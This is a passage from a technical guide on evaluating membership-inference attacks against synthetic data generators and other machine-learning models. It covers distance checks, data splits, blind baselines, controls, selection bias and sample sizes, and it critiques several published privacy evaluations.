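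Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three generators and three data sources. They ran the distance test and two similar checks, one of which counts exact copies. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and data source, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks. The highest failure rate was 12%, for a Bayesian network trained on UK census data.

They then ran a counting-query attack with 1,000 shadow models per target on the datasets that had passed the checks. In most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on a substantial share of the 100 isolated targets, and it exceeded 0.8 on some. For the census data, the attack worked just as well on the datasets that passed as on the full set, so failing the checks did not indicate greater risk.

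Isolated targets are easier to attack, so Yao and colleagues also tested all 1,000 training records on one combination of generator and dataset, a Bayesian network trained on Adult. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54 of them. Each estimate used about 1,000 test datasets, so an AUC of 0.6 would almost never occur by chance. All of these synthetic datasets had passed the checks.

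The most exposed record in the study shows how a distance check can miss an obvious leak. It belongs to the only person in Adult whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets CTGAN produced when trained on this record, and in none of those it produced when trained without it. The attack had an AUC of 0.94. An attacker who searched for the country, without training a classifier, would have an advantage of 0.92 and an AUC of 0.96.

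Country is only one of 15 attributes in the distance check, so it has little weight. The synthetic people from the Netherlands were not the closest records to the target, because they differed from it in other attributes. Yao and colleagues point out that someone could add a check for unique values, but it would catch only this kind of leak. Their attack uses examples to learn which changes matter.

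Diffusion generators gave similar results. Yao and colleagues trained ten models each with TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the distance test. An attack using only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of members at an FPR of zero on most datasets, and more than 10% on some. With 200 non-members per test, random guessing would identify about 0.5% of members.

Some researchers use the average distance as a privacy score instead of a pass-or-fail test, assuming that greater distance means less leakage. A useful score would have a clearly negative correlation with attack success, but across the diffusion models the correlation ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. Ten models per generator are too few for a precise estimate. In a much larger experiment, Ward and colleagues found only a weak relationship, with a correlation of 0.225 between a related distance measure and the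 best attack's AUC. A distance check can still catch a generator that mostly copies its training data, but passing it is poor evidence of privacy.

### Defences and unlearning

A weak attack can also make a privacy defence look effective. A defence is a change to a model or its training meant to reduce leakage. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 critique by Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, who argue that averaging over all training records makes evaluations of defences misleading, because the most vulnerable records may remain exposed. Some evaluations also use weak attacks that are not adapted to the defence. Song and Mittal's tests of two published defences, described earlier, revealed a similar problem.

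An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how an attack can miss the records most at risk. They gave 300 CIFAR-10 images the wrong labels and added them to the training data. A model can learn these labels only by memorising the images, so they should be easy to detect. LiRA and the calibration attack found nearly all of them, and their coverage overlapped almost completely (Jaccard index 0.97). The neural attack of Shokri and colleagues did worse on these images than on ordinary ones, probably because its training examples included nothing like them. Testing a defence with that attack alone would therefore show little about whether the defence protects memorised records.

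The same problem affects machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers often test it by running one membership attack on the records the model should have forgotten. Wang and colleagues warn that another run or a different attack may still detect a record that one run misses, so the test can overstate how much the model has forgotten.

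Suppose a hospital removes 1,000 patients' data from a model, and an attack with a 10% false-positive rate still flags 150 of them as members. A second run also flags 150, and the Jaccard index between the two sets is 0.4. About 86 patients are then flagged in both runs, and about 64 are flagged only in the second. The first run alone is not enough evidence for the hospital to tell those 64 patients that the model no longer retains their data.

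But the hospital shouldn't add up the flags and conclude that 214 patients are still exposed, because each run would flag about 100 of the 1,000 by mistake even if unlearning had worked perfectly. A fairer test compares the unlearned model with one retrained without these patients, using several attacks and the same thresholds for both. If an attack that calibrates its score for each record still separates the two models, some influence remains.

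### How much the attacker should know

Reporting only the highest result across all attacks can overstate the practical risk, because the strongest attacks often assume knowledge that a real attacker may lack. This is why Ward and colleagues prefer attacks that don't depend on knowing the generator. They also point out that a dataset can look very unsafe against an attacker who knows the generator and much safer against one who doesn't, which makes studies with different assumptions hard to compare.

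Several experiments show how much the attacker's knowledge matters. When Yao and colleagues gave the attacker the trained TabDDPM model as well as its output, the attack found more than 20% of members at a false-positive rate of zero on all ten datasets. Guepin and colleagues found that attacks using counting queries became much less accurate when the attacker had no real reference data. Wang and colleagues found that single attacks on image classifiers did no better than chance when the shadow data came from a different source.

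Data holders can't depend on keeping their choice of generator secret, however. Attackers can try several popular generators, much as Salem and colleagues recovered most of an attack's performance by pooling shadow models from three families. Details of the software may also appear in a paper or a job advertisement. If they come out after a synthetic dataset is public, the data holder can't withdraw the copies that other people have made.

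A sensible answer is to group the results by what the attacker knows and report the highest figure in each group.

| What the attacker has | Suitable attacks | Who this might be |
|---|---|---|
| The synthetic data only | Distance to the closest record | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Also reference records | Gen-LRA, DPI, DCR-Diff | An insurer with its own customer records |
| Also the generator's code and settings | Counting queries with shadow generators, MAMA-MIA | Someone who knows which software the hospital used |
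| Also the trained generator | Attacks on the model's internal losses | An employee, or a partner who received the model |

Grouping also helps check the evaluation. An attacker in a lower row can ignore the extra knowledge and use any attack from the rows above, so the best achievable result can't fall as the attacker learns more. If the measured result falls by more than sampling error, the attacks in the lower row are badly tuned or lack training examples. The evaluator should then carry the better result down to that row.

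Which row matters most depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Differential privacy guarantees protection whatever the attacker knows, so a test of that guarantee can use any row, even if the attacker is unrealistic. The second row is the relevant one for estimating the risk from an insurer. The third row deserves considerable weight when a hospital is deciding whether to publish, because its choice of software may not stay secret.

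## Splitting the data and reading training and test accuracy

A membership-inference evaluation involves two data splits whose parts have the same names. The data holder divides people's records into those that train the target model and those that don't. The evaluator divides labelled examples into sets for training the attack, choosing its settings and measuring its performance. "Training accuracy" can therefore refer to either the target model or the attack, and confusing the two can reverse a conclusion about privacy.

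| Split | What it contains | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Records that trained the target model or generator | The attack tries to recognise them |
| Non-members | Comparable records that did not | They show how often the attack accuses the wrong people |
| Attack-training examples | Feature vectors labelled "in" or "out" | Fitting the attack classifier |
| Validation examples | Other labelled vectors | Choosing features, classifier, settings and threshold |
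| Attack-test examples | Labelled vectors the attack has not met before | Measuring the finished attack |

Each of the attack's three splits contains both members, which come from a model's training set, and non-members, which come from its test set. For example, Shokri and colleagues query each shadow model with its own test records, label the outputs "out" and add them to the attack's training data.

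A large gap between training and test accuracy in a predictive model is a leak that the correctness rule described earlier can exploit directly, whereas the same gap in the attack classifier means that the classifier has only memorised its examples.

### Building the splits

For a shadow-model attack on a generator, each example is a whole synthetic dataset and the target record is fixed. The evaluator can build the splits as follows.

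1. **Divide the reference records.** Put the target aside and divide the other records at random into three pools with no records in common, for attack training, validation and testing.
2. **Run the shadow-model pipeline within each pool.** Train generators with and without the target as before, and take one labelled synthetic dataset from each.

Guepin and colleagues test their attack on synthetic datasets built the same way as the training datasets but from a disjoint set of records. The target has to appear in all three splits, because the classifier is learning to detect that one person. To test a particular release, the evaluator can instead train every test generator on the private dataset, either with or without the target, and vary the random starting point.

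For a predictive model, each example is the model's output on one record. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) divides the data into three disjoint parts. The first part holds the 5,000 records whose membership the attack has to guess. The target model trains on a random half of these plus records from the second part. Each of 50 shadow models trains on its own random half of the 5,000 plus records from the third part. At least three quarters of the target model's training records are never used to train any shadow model.

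In this design, the same record can produce both attack-training and attack-test examples. This is valid because a separate random draw determines membership for each model, so knowing which shadow models trained on a record doesn't help predict whether the target did. For validation, the evaluator can hold back ten of the 50 shadow models and attack each as if it were the target.

Attacks that score single records against one synthetic dataset need fewer splits. Ward and colleagues use 80% of each table to train the generator and divide the rest equally between non-members and reference records. With 10,000 records, that gives 8,000 members, 1,000 non-members and 1,000 reference records. They keep this partition fixed across five runs and change only the generator's random seed, so differences between runs don't come from training on different records. They justify the small holdout by arguing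 that data holders are unlikely to give up half or two thirds of their records for a privacy test. If the attack also trains a classifier on labelled records, the evaluator has to divide the members and non-members again into attack-training, validation and test examples.

### Reading the two accuracies together

The table assumes equal numbers of "in" and "out" examples, so guessing scores 0.5.

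| Attack's training accuracy | Attack's test accuracy | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | These features contain no signal, or the classifier is too weak to use it | Try other features and a more flexible classifier |
| Near 1.0 | Near 0.5 | The attack memorised its examples, which is no evidence of privacy | Restrict the classifier, use fewer features or train more shadow models |
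| 0.80 | 0.65 | Leakage, with some memorisation | Report the test result, and expect a better attack to find more |
| High | High | Leakage, or a flaw in the split | Check the split before reporting anything |
| Near 0.5 | High | Probably an error, such as test groups that differ for another reason | Compare how the training and test examples were made |
| Any | Well below 0.5 | Reversed labels, related examples on both sides of the split, or too few independent test models | Check the labels, then the grouping |

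Only the test accuracy estimates leakage. An attacker who faces a real release doesn't have its label, so accuracy on examples whose labels the classifier has already seen doesn't measure the privacy risk. For example, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier has a training accuracy of 1.00 as long as no two examples with different labels have identical features, because every training example is its own nearest neighbour. Reporting that accuracy as leakage would give an advantage of 1 no matter how safe the release was.

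Training accuracy is still worth reporting because it helps explain a weak test result. Suppose test accuracy is 0.52. If training accuracy is 0.53, the classifier found almost nothing to fit, and more data of the same kind will probably not help. If it is 1.00, the classifier had plenty of capacity but fitted patterns that mostly don't carry over to the test set. Low training accuracy can also point to a bug, since a flexible classifier that can't fit its training examples may be receiving constant features.

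### A random forest that scores 1.00 and 0.52

Suppose an evaluator trains a forest of 100 trees on 400 synthetic datasets and tests it on another 200, with every dataset coming from a separate generator. The trees are fully grown, so each keeps splitting the training data until every final group contains only one label. The training accuracy is 1.00 and the test accuracy is 0.52.

The forest would have a training accuracy of about 1.00 even if the labels were random. Each tree trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which includes about 63% of the examples, and a fully grown tree labels those correctly. For any one training example, about 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the right label, which is a majority even if the other 37 are all wrong.

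On the test set, 104 of 200 guesses were right. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 31% of the time, so the evaluator can't conclude that the release leaks. The evaluator also can't conclude that it is private, because this forest may have missed a real signal by fitting accidental patterns.

1. **Check the out-of-bag accuracy.** For each training example, count only the votes of trees that did not train on it. A figure near 0.5 confirms the memorisation without using any test data.
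2. **Restrict the trees.** Require at least 10 or 20 examples in each final group, or limit the depth to about five. Training accuracy will fall, but the change is an improvement only if validation accuracy rises.
3. **Simplify the features.** Replace thousands of correlations with a few dozen counting queries about the target, and fit a logistic regression with a strong penalty as well.
4. **Train more shadow generators.** This is the most expensive step, so it makes sense to leave it until the others have failed.

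If restricting the trees lowers training accuracy to 0.74 and raises validation accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61, the features contained a membership signal that the original forest mostly missed. If validation accuracy stays near 0.5 in every trial, the evaluator can report that these attacks found no leakage. All these trials should use the validation examples, not the 200 test datasets.

### Datasets from the same generator belong together

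Once a generator is trained, drawing another synthetic dataset from it takes little time, so evaluators often draw many. Stadler and colleagues sample several datasets from each trained model, and Oprisanu and colleagues draw 100. The latter's printed algorithm trains two generators on each of five reference samples, one with the target and one without it, so the attack trains on 1,000 synthetic datasets from only ten generators.

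Those 1,000 datasets are not independent examples. Suppose that the target has no effect, but each generator has a quirk, such as a slightly different average age in its datasets. A random 80:20 split puts about 80 datasets from every generator in the training part and about 20 in the test part. The classifier can learn that an average age between 44.1 and 44.3 means "in", because one of the "in" generators produces that average. It will then score close to 1.00 in both training and testing, but would do no better than guessing on datasets from a new generator.

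The remedy is to split by generator, putting all the datasets from one generator in the same split. When a "with" generator and a "without" generator share the same other records, as in this algorithm, the datasets from both should go in the same split. Otherwise, a test dataset from the "with" generator may look most like the training datasets from its paired "without" generator. The classifier then tends to mislabel it, which can push test accuracy below 0.5. With only five pairs, the evaluator can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until each pair has been tested.

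Grouping also affects how much a test result is worth. Suppose the test uses G generators with m datasets each, and ρ is the correlation between the attack's successes on two datasets from the same generator. The test is then about as informative as the following number of independent datasets:

G × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the genome tests, each group of 100 test datasets comes from two generators, so G is 2 and m is 50. The 100 datasets are equivalent to about 17 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to two if ρ is 1. Drawing one dataset from each of 100 generators would give a far more precise result but require 50 times as many training runs.

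### Checking the printed privacy-gain formula

The earlier explanation for the k-nearest-neighbour results on the genomes was that the classifier gave one label to all 50 datasets from a generator. This is an inference, because the published description doesn't include the individual guesses. That explanation allows only four outcomes. The last two columns of the table show the privacy gain under two readings of the formula.

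| Label for the 50 sets without the target | Label for the 50 sets with it | Correct guesses | Gain from correct guesses | Gain from the printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Out" | "In" | 100 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "In" | "In" | 50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| "Out" | "Out" | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "In" | "Out" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Either reading produces the three values that account for nearly all the k-nearest-neighbour results for the restricted Boltzmann machine on the CEU genomes.

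The readings differ because the printed formula averages the probability that the attack outputs 1, its label for "in", over all 100 test datasets. A perfect attack outputs 1 for half of them, so the average is 0.5 and the gain is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, the same value the text gives for random guessing. Taken literally, the formula also gives the worst privacy score to an attack that labels everything "in".

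The paper by Stadler and colleagues introduced this measure, and its first version supports reading the probability as the chance of a correct guess. It defines the gain as half the difference between the attacker's probability of guessing correctly from the real data and from the synthetic data. If the attacker is always right with the real data, this reduces to (1 − p)/2, the formula used earlier to convert between the two scales.

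Only the code could show which version produced the published figures. If the code followed the printed formula, a gain below 0.25 would mean only that the classifier predicted "in" more than half the time, and the comparison of classifiers on the genomes would be meaningless. Publishing the true and false positive rates alongside the gain would remove the ambiguity.

### Encoders and feature selection

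Before an attack can compare records, encoders have to turn categories into numbers and put numerical columns on a common scale. They learn the list of categories and each column's range from data. If they learn from the members' records, they can leak membership in much the same way as a generator that reads its ranges from the private table.

Suppose the evaluator rescales hospital bills so that the smallest bill among the members becomes 0 and the largest, $10 million, becomes 1. A non-member with a bill of $12 million gets a value of 1.2. Any value above 1 then proves that the record is a non-member, although this information did not come from the synthetic data. Similarly, if the encoder creates one column for each category found among the members, a record whose category has no column must be a non-member.

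Ward and colleagues prevent this by fitting encoders only to the synthetic data or the reference data, both of which their attacker has. For shadow-model attacks, the means and standard deviations used to standardise the features should come from the attack-training examples alone.

The same rule applies to selecting features. Suppose 4,950 correlations are pure noise and the evaluator has 100 labelled synthetic datasets. If the evaluator uses all 100 labels to pick the 20 correlations that best separate "in" from "out", and only then splits the data, the attack will typically score about 90% on the test part, because the test labels helped determine which chance differences were kept. If the evaluator selects the features using only the attack-training part, the score falls to about 50%.

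### Members and non-members from different populations

An attack can also succeed because the members and non-members differed before training, as in the earlier example of patients from two hospitals.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how common this problem had become in research on large text and image models. They built blind attacks, which try to tell members from non-members without using a trained model. On all eight evaluation sets they examined, a blind attack beat the best published result from attacks that used the model. The table lists five of these sets.

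| Evaluation set | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from 2023 onwards | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Scientific preprints | Papers from before March 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
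| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019 | Books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The blind attacks are very simple. For the preprints, the attack labeled a paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022. For Project Gutenberg, the books in the evaluation set were already matched by original publication date, but the site had changed details of the text it adds at the front of each book, such as a link ending that went from ".htm" to ".html". A blind attack using only the books' own text still found 16.6% of members at a 1% FPR.

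These results don't prove that the published attacks extracted nothing from the models. They mean that the evaluations can't tell whether the attacks did.

Blind attacks also need careful splits. Das and colleagues train their word-based classifiers on 80% of the examples and test them on the other 20%. With BookMIA, passages by one author could fall on both sides of the split, so the classifier might recognise character names. When they kept all of each author's passages on the same side, the blind AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803. Part of the original score came from the flawed split, but the difference between members and non-members was still large.

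Evaluators can run a similar check on tabular data in minutes. They leave out the synthetic data, train the attack's classifiers to separate the raw member records from the raw non-member records, and test them on held-out records. The AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.60, an attack with an AUC of 0.62 is no evidence of leakage. The best way to prevent differences between the two groups is to assign records to them at random before training. Any later filtering has to be the same for both, so if the hospital drops incomplete records before training, the evaluator should drop incomplete non-members as well.

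When random assignment is no longer possible, a model that never saw the data can serve as the baseline. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used this method on models that train on many tables and can then make predictions for a new one without retraining. Their attack guesses whether an entire table was in the training data. They ran the same procedure on the target model and on TabPFN-2.5, which had trained on none of the tables in question, and counted only the target model's excess over this baseline as leakage. They also repeated feature selection each time they left out a table for testing.

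| Target model | Attack classifier | AUC, target model | AUC, blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.714 | 0.258 |
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | XGBoost | 0.992 | 0.697 | 0.295 |
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.994 | 0.689 | 0.306 |
| TabDPT | Logistic regression | 0.675 | 0.686 | −0.011 |
| TabDPT | XGBoost | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.060 |
| TabDPT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.695 | 0.611 | 0.084 |

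SAP-RPT-1-OSS clearly leaks, but less than its AUC of 0.99 alone would suggest. For TabDPT, an evaluator using only logistic regression and no baseline would report an AUC of 0.675 as leakage, even though the same attack did slightly better on a model that had never seen the data. XGBoost has the highest AUC for TabDPT, but TabPFN-2.5 has the highest excess over the baseline, so the baseline can also change which classifier looks best. The excesses for TabDPT are uncertain by about 0.03 to 0.04, so TabPFN-2.5 may not actually have the highest one.

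### Separating members from non-members, not real from synthetic

Both groups in a membership test, members and non-members, must consist of real records. A classifier that separates real records from synthetic ones measures how realistic the synthetic data are, but it can be a useful step inside an attack. LOGAN, one of the attacks in the library by Ward and colleagues, trains a classifier to separate synthetic records from reference records and uses its score to rank real people. The evaluation still compares members with non-members.

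Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) may have mixed up the two tests in *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*. They asked OpenAI's o1 language model to generate intensive-care records in the format of the eICU hospital database, then ran a membership inference attack. With 5 and 10 columns, the attack's AUC was 0.4509 and 0.4415, which they interpret as strong privacy. With more columns, the attack was much more successful, and they describe the result as a "complete compromise of privacy".

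The paper never defines the members and non-members. The language model received a sample of real patient records with its instructions, instead of training on a hospital table in the usual way. The researchers suggest that fewer than 100 records are enough. The patients in that sample would be the natural members, but nothing indicates that the attack tested them against comparable patients left out of it.

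They suggest that the attack improved because the data became less realistic as the number of columns grew. This also points to the attack testing realism, since unrealistic data are easier to distinguish from real data but needn't reveal more about who was in the sample. Real leakage is still possible, because a more detailed record could make a copied patient easier to recognise. We can't tell from the published account which explanation is right, so it would be wrong to cite the result as evidence that wide tables from language models expose patients.

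The favourable results are also hard to interpret. An AUC of 0.4415 means that, at some threshold, the false positive rate exceeds the true positive rate by at least 0.0585, but the paper reports a membership advantage of only 0.0032 for the same attack. The paper's formula for advantage compares the probabilities of individual scores, which is not the same as subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate.

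### Positive and negative controls

Controls test the evaluation itself. A negative control removes any real connection between the features and the labels, so the attack should score about 0.5. In a positive control, the evaluator plants a leak that the attack should detect.

Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026), in *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, used both. Their generator penalises synthetic records close to real ones and rejects exact copies of training records. From 10,000 artificial hospital records with eight columns, they used 9,000 to train the generator and left out 1,000. After removing duplicates and profiles that occurred in both groups, they had 993 members and 993 non-members. They divided each class into 397 records for training the attack, 297 for choosing the attack and its threshold, and 299 for testing.

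The negative control was a classifier trained on permuted labels. The positive control used a copy of the training data in place of the synthetic data, and its AUC was 1. On the real release, the attack chosen on the validation records had an average test AUC of 0.4984 over twenty random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0290.

An attack that looks for unusually large distances from the synthetic data had an AUC of 0.5483 in one split, which alone might have looked like a small leak, but its average over all twenty splits was 0.4915. With 299 members and 299 non-members, the AUC from random guessing has a standard error of about 0.024, so one result of 0.548 among several attacks is unremarkable. The twenty splits reuse the same people and the same synthetic data, however, so they don't show how the results would change if the generator were trained again.

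Rejecting exact copies also creates a small leak. Nine synthetic records matched people who were left out of the training data, and by design none matched a member. An attacker who knows the rule can be certain that anyone whose exact record appears in the release was not a member. This affects very few people here, but an evaluator should test for it by running distance attacks in both directions, as Massoli and Spagnuolo did.

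A negative control can detect a grouping flaw only if the evaluator permutes the labels of whole generators before splitting the data. Suppose ten generators supply 1,000 datasets and the evaluator mistakenly splits the datasets at random. Permuting the 1,000 labels one by one breaks the link between each generator's quirks and its label, so the control scores 0.5 and doesn't reveal the mistake. If all the datasets from a generator keep the same permuted label, the classifier can still recognise the generator, and a score near 1.00 exposes the flaw. Neither version detects a difference between the member and non-member populations, because permuting mixes the groups, so the evaluator needs a blind baseline to check for one.

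A complete copy of the training data is an easy positive control. It can reveal swapped labels or a broken distance calculation, but not whether the attack would notice a weaker leak. A better control copies only a share q of the members into an otherwise safe release. If the attack ranks the copied members above everyone else and guesses about the rest, its AUC is

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 + q/2

Copying 20% of members gives an AUC of 0.60, about four standard errors above chance with 299 test records in each class. Copying 5% gives 0.525, which is indistinguishable from chance on a single split, even though the release contains those members' exact records. The true positive rate at a very low false positive rate would reveal the copies, because the attack would find about 15 of the 299 members without flagging any non-members. In the experiment by Massoli and Spagnuolo, thresholds set for a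 1% false positive rate found 0.86% of members and wrongly flagged 0.78% of non-members, averaged over ten further releases. This is stronger evidence against copying than an AUC near 0.5.

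## Selecting the strongest configuration and reporting the result

If an evaluator tries several combinations of feature extractor and classifier and reports the highest test score, that score will usually overstate how well the attack works. The model can even appear to leak when it does not.

### The best of twelve test scores

Suppose a release leaks nothing, and the evaluator tries three classifiers with each of four feature sets, for 12 configurations. Each configuration has a true accuracy of 0.50 and makes 100 independent guesses, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best accuracy is 0.50 + 1.63 × 0.05, or about 0.58, which gives an apparent advantage of 0.16.

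Real configurations share their test examples and often misclassify the same ones, which reduces the bias. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The expected best accuracy is then about 0.56 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.53 for ρ = 0.9.

The bias nearly disappears when one attack is clearly better than the rest. An attack with a true accuracy of 0.75 will almost always beat eleven that perform at chance, so picking the highest score barely inflates the result. The bias is largest when all the attacks are about equally accurate, including when none of them works.

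*MIA-EPT* may report a result slightly inflated by selection. It mentions choosing the classifier on a validation set, but describes only 25 training instances and 5 test instances of each generator, and reports the configuration that did best on the test instances. Against ClavaDDPM, that configuration found 22.0% of members at a false positive rate of 10%. On the competition's hidden tables, the attack found 20.0%. Two classifiers and every non-empty subset of the five features would give 62 configurations. If their scores had a correlation of 0.8, choosing the best one would by itself add about 2 percentage points, enough to account for the gap. But the gap is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it just as well.

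Competitions use hidden test data partly because a few of several hundred useless attacks would score well by chance on any small test set. The MIDST challenge received more than 700 attack submissions, according to the Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*.

### Three ways to correct for the choice

The simplest remedy is to choose the configuration, its settings and its threshold on validation examples, then run only that attack on the test examples. The test score is then an unbiased estimate of the chosen attack's performance. Because validation scores are noisy, the chosen attack may not be the best of the twelve, so the result tends to understate what the best one could do. If an evaluator dislikes the result and tries another configuration on the same test examples, those examples are now being used for validation, and the evaluator needs new test examples.

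If there are too few examples for a separate validation set, the evaluator can test every configuration and require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A single attack needs at least 59 correct guesses out of 100 to keep the probability of a false alarm below 5%. With 12 attacks, the limit for each is 0.05/12, or about 0.4%, so each needs at least 64 correct guesses. The number of tests must include configurations that the evaluator tried and abandoned. The correction is valid however the scores are correlated, but it's stricter than necessary when the attacks mostly agree.

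A permutation test accounts for the correlation between the attacks' accuracies. The evaluator keeps every attack's guesses on the test examples, shuffles the true labels, recalculates all 12 accuracies and records the highest. Repeating this 999 times shows how high the best accuracy tends to be when the guesses are unrelated to the labels. If 19 of the shuffled maxima equal or exceed the highest accuracy with the true labels, the p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.02. None of the attacks needs retraining, so the test takes seconds. As with the negative control described earlier, all the datasets from one generator must receive the same shuffled label.

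Both corrections help the evaluator decide whether at least one attack has detected a leak. The best score is still biased, however, so a good estimate of the leak's size requires fresh examples.

### How TAPAS separates choosing from measuring

TAPAS, the toolbox by Houssiau and colleagues, builds this separation into its test of differential privacy. It picks an attack and a threshold on 10% of the test samples, then uses the other 90% to estimate a lower bound on ε. Rearranging the limits that differential privacy places on every attack gives

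e^ε ≥ max[ (TPR − δ)/FPR , (1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR) ]

Suppose the chosen threshold gives a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 10%, measured on 1,125 synthetic datasets of each kind, and δ is negligible. The ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 3, so the point estimate of ε is ln 3, or 1.10. Given sampling error, the true positive rate could be as low as 27.3% and the false positive rate as high as 11.9%, so the lower bound on ε is ln(27.3/11.9) = 0.83.

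Houssiau and colleagues ran this procedure on MST with ε set to 10, using the counting-query attack described earlier. The 95% interval for the estimated ε was 0.86 to 1.39. At an ε of 1.39, one person's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 4, compared with about 22,000 at an ε of 10.

They find it surprising that the interval does not contain 10 and offer three explanations. The proof for MST may overstate its leakage in general. It may be loose only for the two datasets in the test, which they sampled at random instead of constructing a worst case. Or a better attack may exist. They leave the question open, but note that the guarantee covers the generator's fitted parameters and that drawing a synthetic table from those parameters adds randomness, which is a likely source of slack.

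The gap seems less surprising given that the interval covers only the sampling error in one attack's success, so other attacks might exceed 1.39. The test was also too small to confirm a value of 10. If the 2,250 remaining datasets were split evenly between the two kinds, even a perfect attack would give a lower bound of only about 5.7. The useful number is the measured lower bound of 0.86, which would refute a claim that MST had been run with ε = 0.5.

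On a small selection set, this procedure may choose an extreme threshold just because it produces no false positives there, which makes the ratio infinite. Ranking thresholds by the lower bound on ε, calculated within the selection set, avoids this problem.

### How many test cases are enough

For an accuracy p measured on n independent cases, the usual 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

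With 200 cases and an accuracy of 0.50, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.07 for accuracy. The interval for advantage is twice as wide, at ±0.14. An evaluator who measures exactly 0.50 can therefore say that this attack's advantage is probably below 0.14, but not that it is zero. Halving the interval takes four times as many cases, and reaching ±0.02 in accuracy takes about 2,400. The approximation fails when accuracy is near 0 or 1, where the Clopper-Pearson interval is better.

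True positive rates at low false positive rates need far more data, because only a handful of non-members determine the threshold.

| False positive rate | Non-members needed to confirm the rate if none is a false positive | Non-members for 10 expected false positives | Non-members for 100 expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

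The second column uses 95% confidence. Ten expected false positives is a bare minimum. If 10 of 1,000 non-members exceed the threshold, the 95% interval for the false positive rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. The number of members also matters. Identifying 20 of 1,000 members gives a true positive rate of 2%, with an interval of 1.2% to 3.1%, which only just excludes the 1% expected from guessing.

Collecting 10,000 non-member cases is manageable when the attack scores one record at a time. In a shadow-model attack on a single target, each non-member case is a separately trained generator, and very few evaluators can train that many. Where the data support it, reporting the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate is better than reporting a figure at 0.1% that rests on one or two datasets.

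Inserting many test records at once takes less computation, because one training run yields many guesses. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* describes a test in which the evaluator adds some of a set of canary records to the input data, runs the generator, and scores a simulated attacker on guessing which canaries were included. But the guesses share that run's peculiarities, so the simple interval above may be too narrow.

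### How the metric changes the winner

Two attacks can change rank when the metric changes if their ROC curves cross. For example, attack A might recognise 20% of members with certainty and guess about everyone else, while attack B, whose scores are assumed to be normally distributed, scores members slightly higher on average than non-members.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.65 |
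| TPR at 10% FPR | 28% | 23% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 20.8% | 3.7% |

An evaluator who selects by AUC will choose B and report that the attack finds 3.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate, although A finds nearly six times as many.

In the TabDDPM results in *MIA-EPT*, the best configuration also depends on the metric, though the differences are smaller and could be due to chance. The configuration with the highest true positive rate at 10% FPR (0.204) has an AUC of 0.562, while the one with the highest AUC (0.567) has a true positive rate of 0.184.

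The evaluator should choose the main metric before seeing any results and use it to select the configuration. For a release that could harm a few identifiable people, that metric should be the true positive rate at the lowest false positive rate the test can measure. AUC is more useful for comparing generators when the test set is small. If both metrics matter, the evaluator can select one configuration for each and report both, but needs to count this as two choices.

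### Averages, individual people and the best attack for each

An average over targets can hide the people at most risk. Yao and colleagues found outlier records with an AUC above 0.8 in synthetic datasets that common industry checks had rated as private. If 50 of 1,000 people have an AUC of 0.9 and everyone else has 0.5, the average is 0.52, which most readers would find reassuring. A report should therefore give the average, the highest individual result, and the number of people above stated thresholds.

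Selection also biases the highest individual result upward. If 1,000 people are safe and the evaluator tests each on 100 cases, the attack will reach an accuracy of at least 0.60 on about 28 of them by luck, and its highest score will be around 0.66. The evaluator should retest the apparently exposed people on fresh outputs or correct the intervals for the number of people tested.

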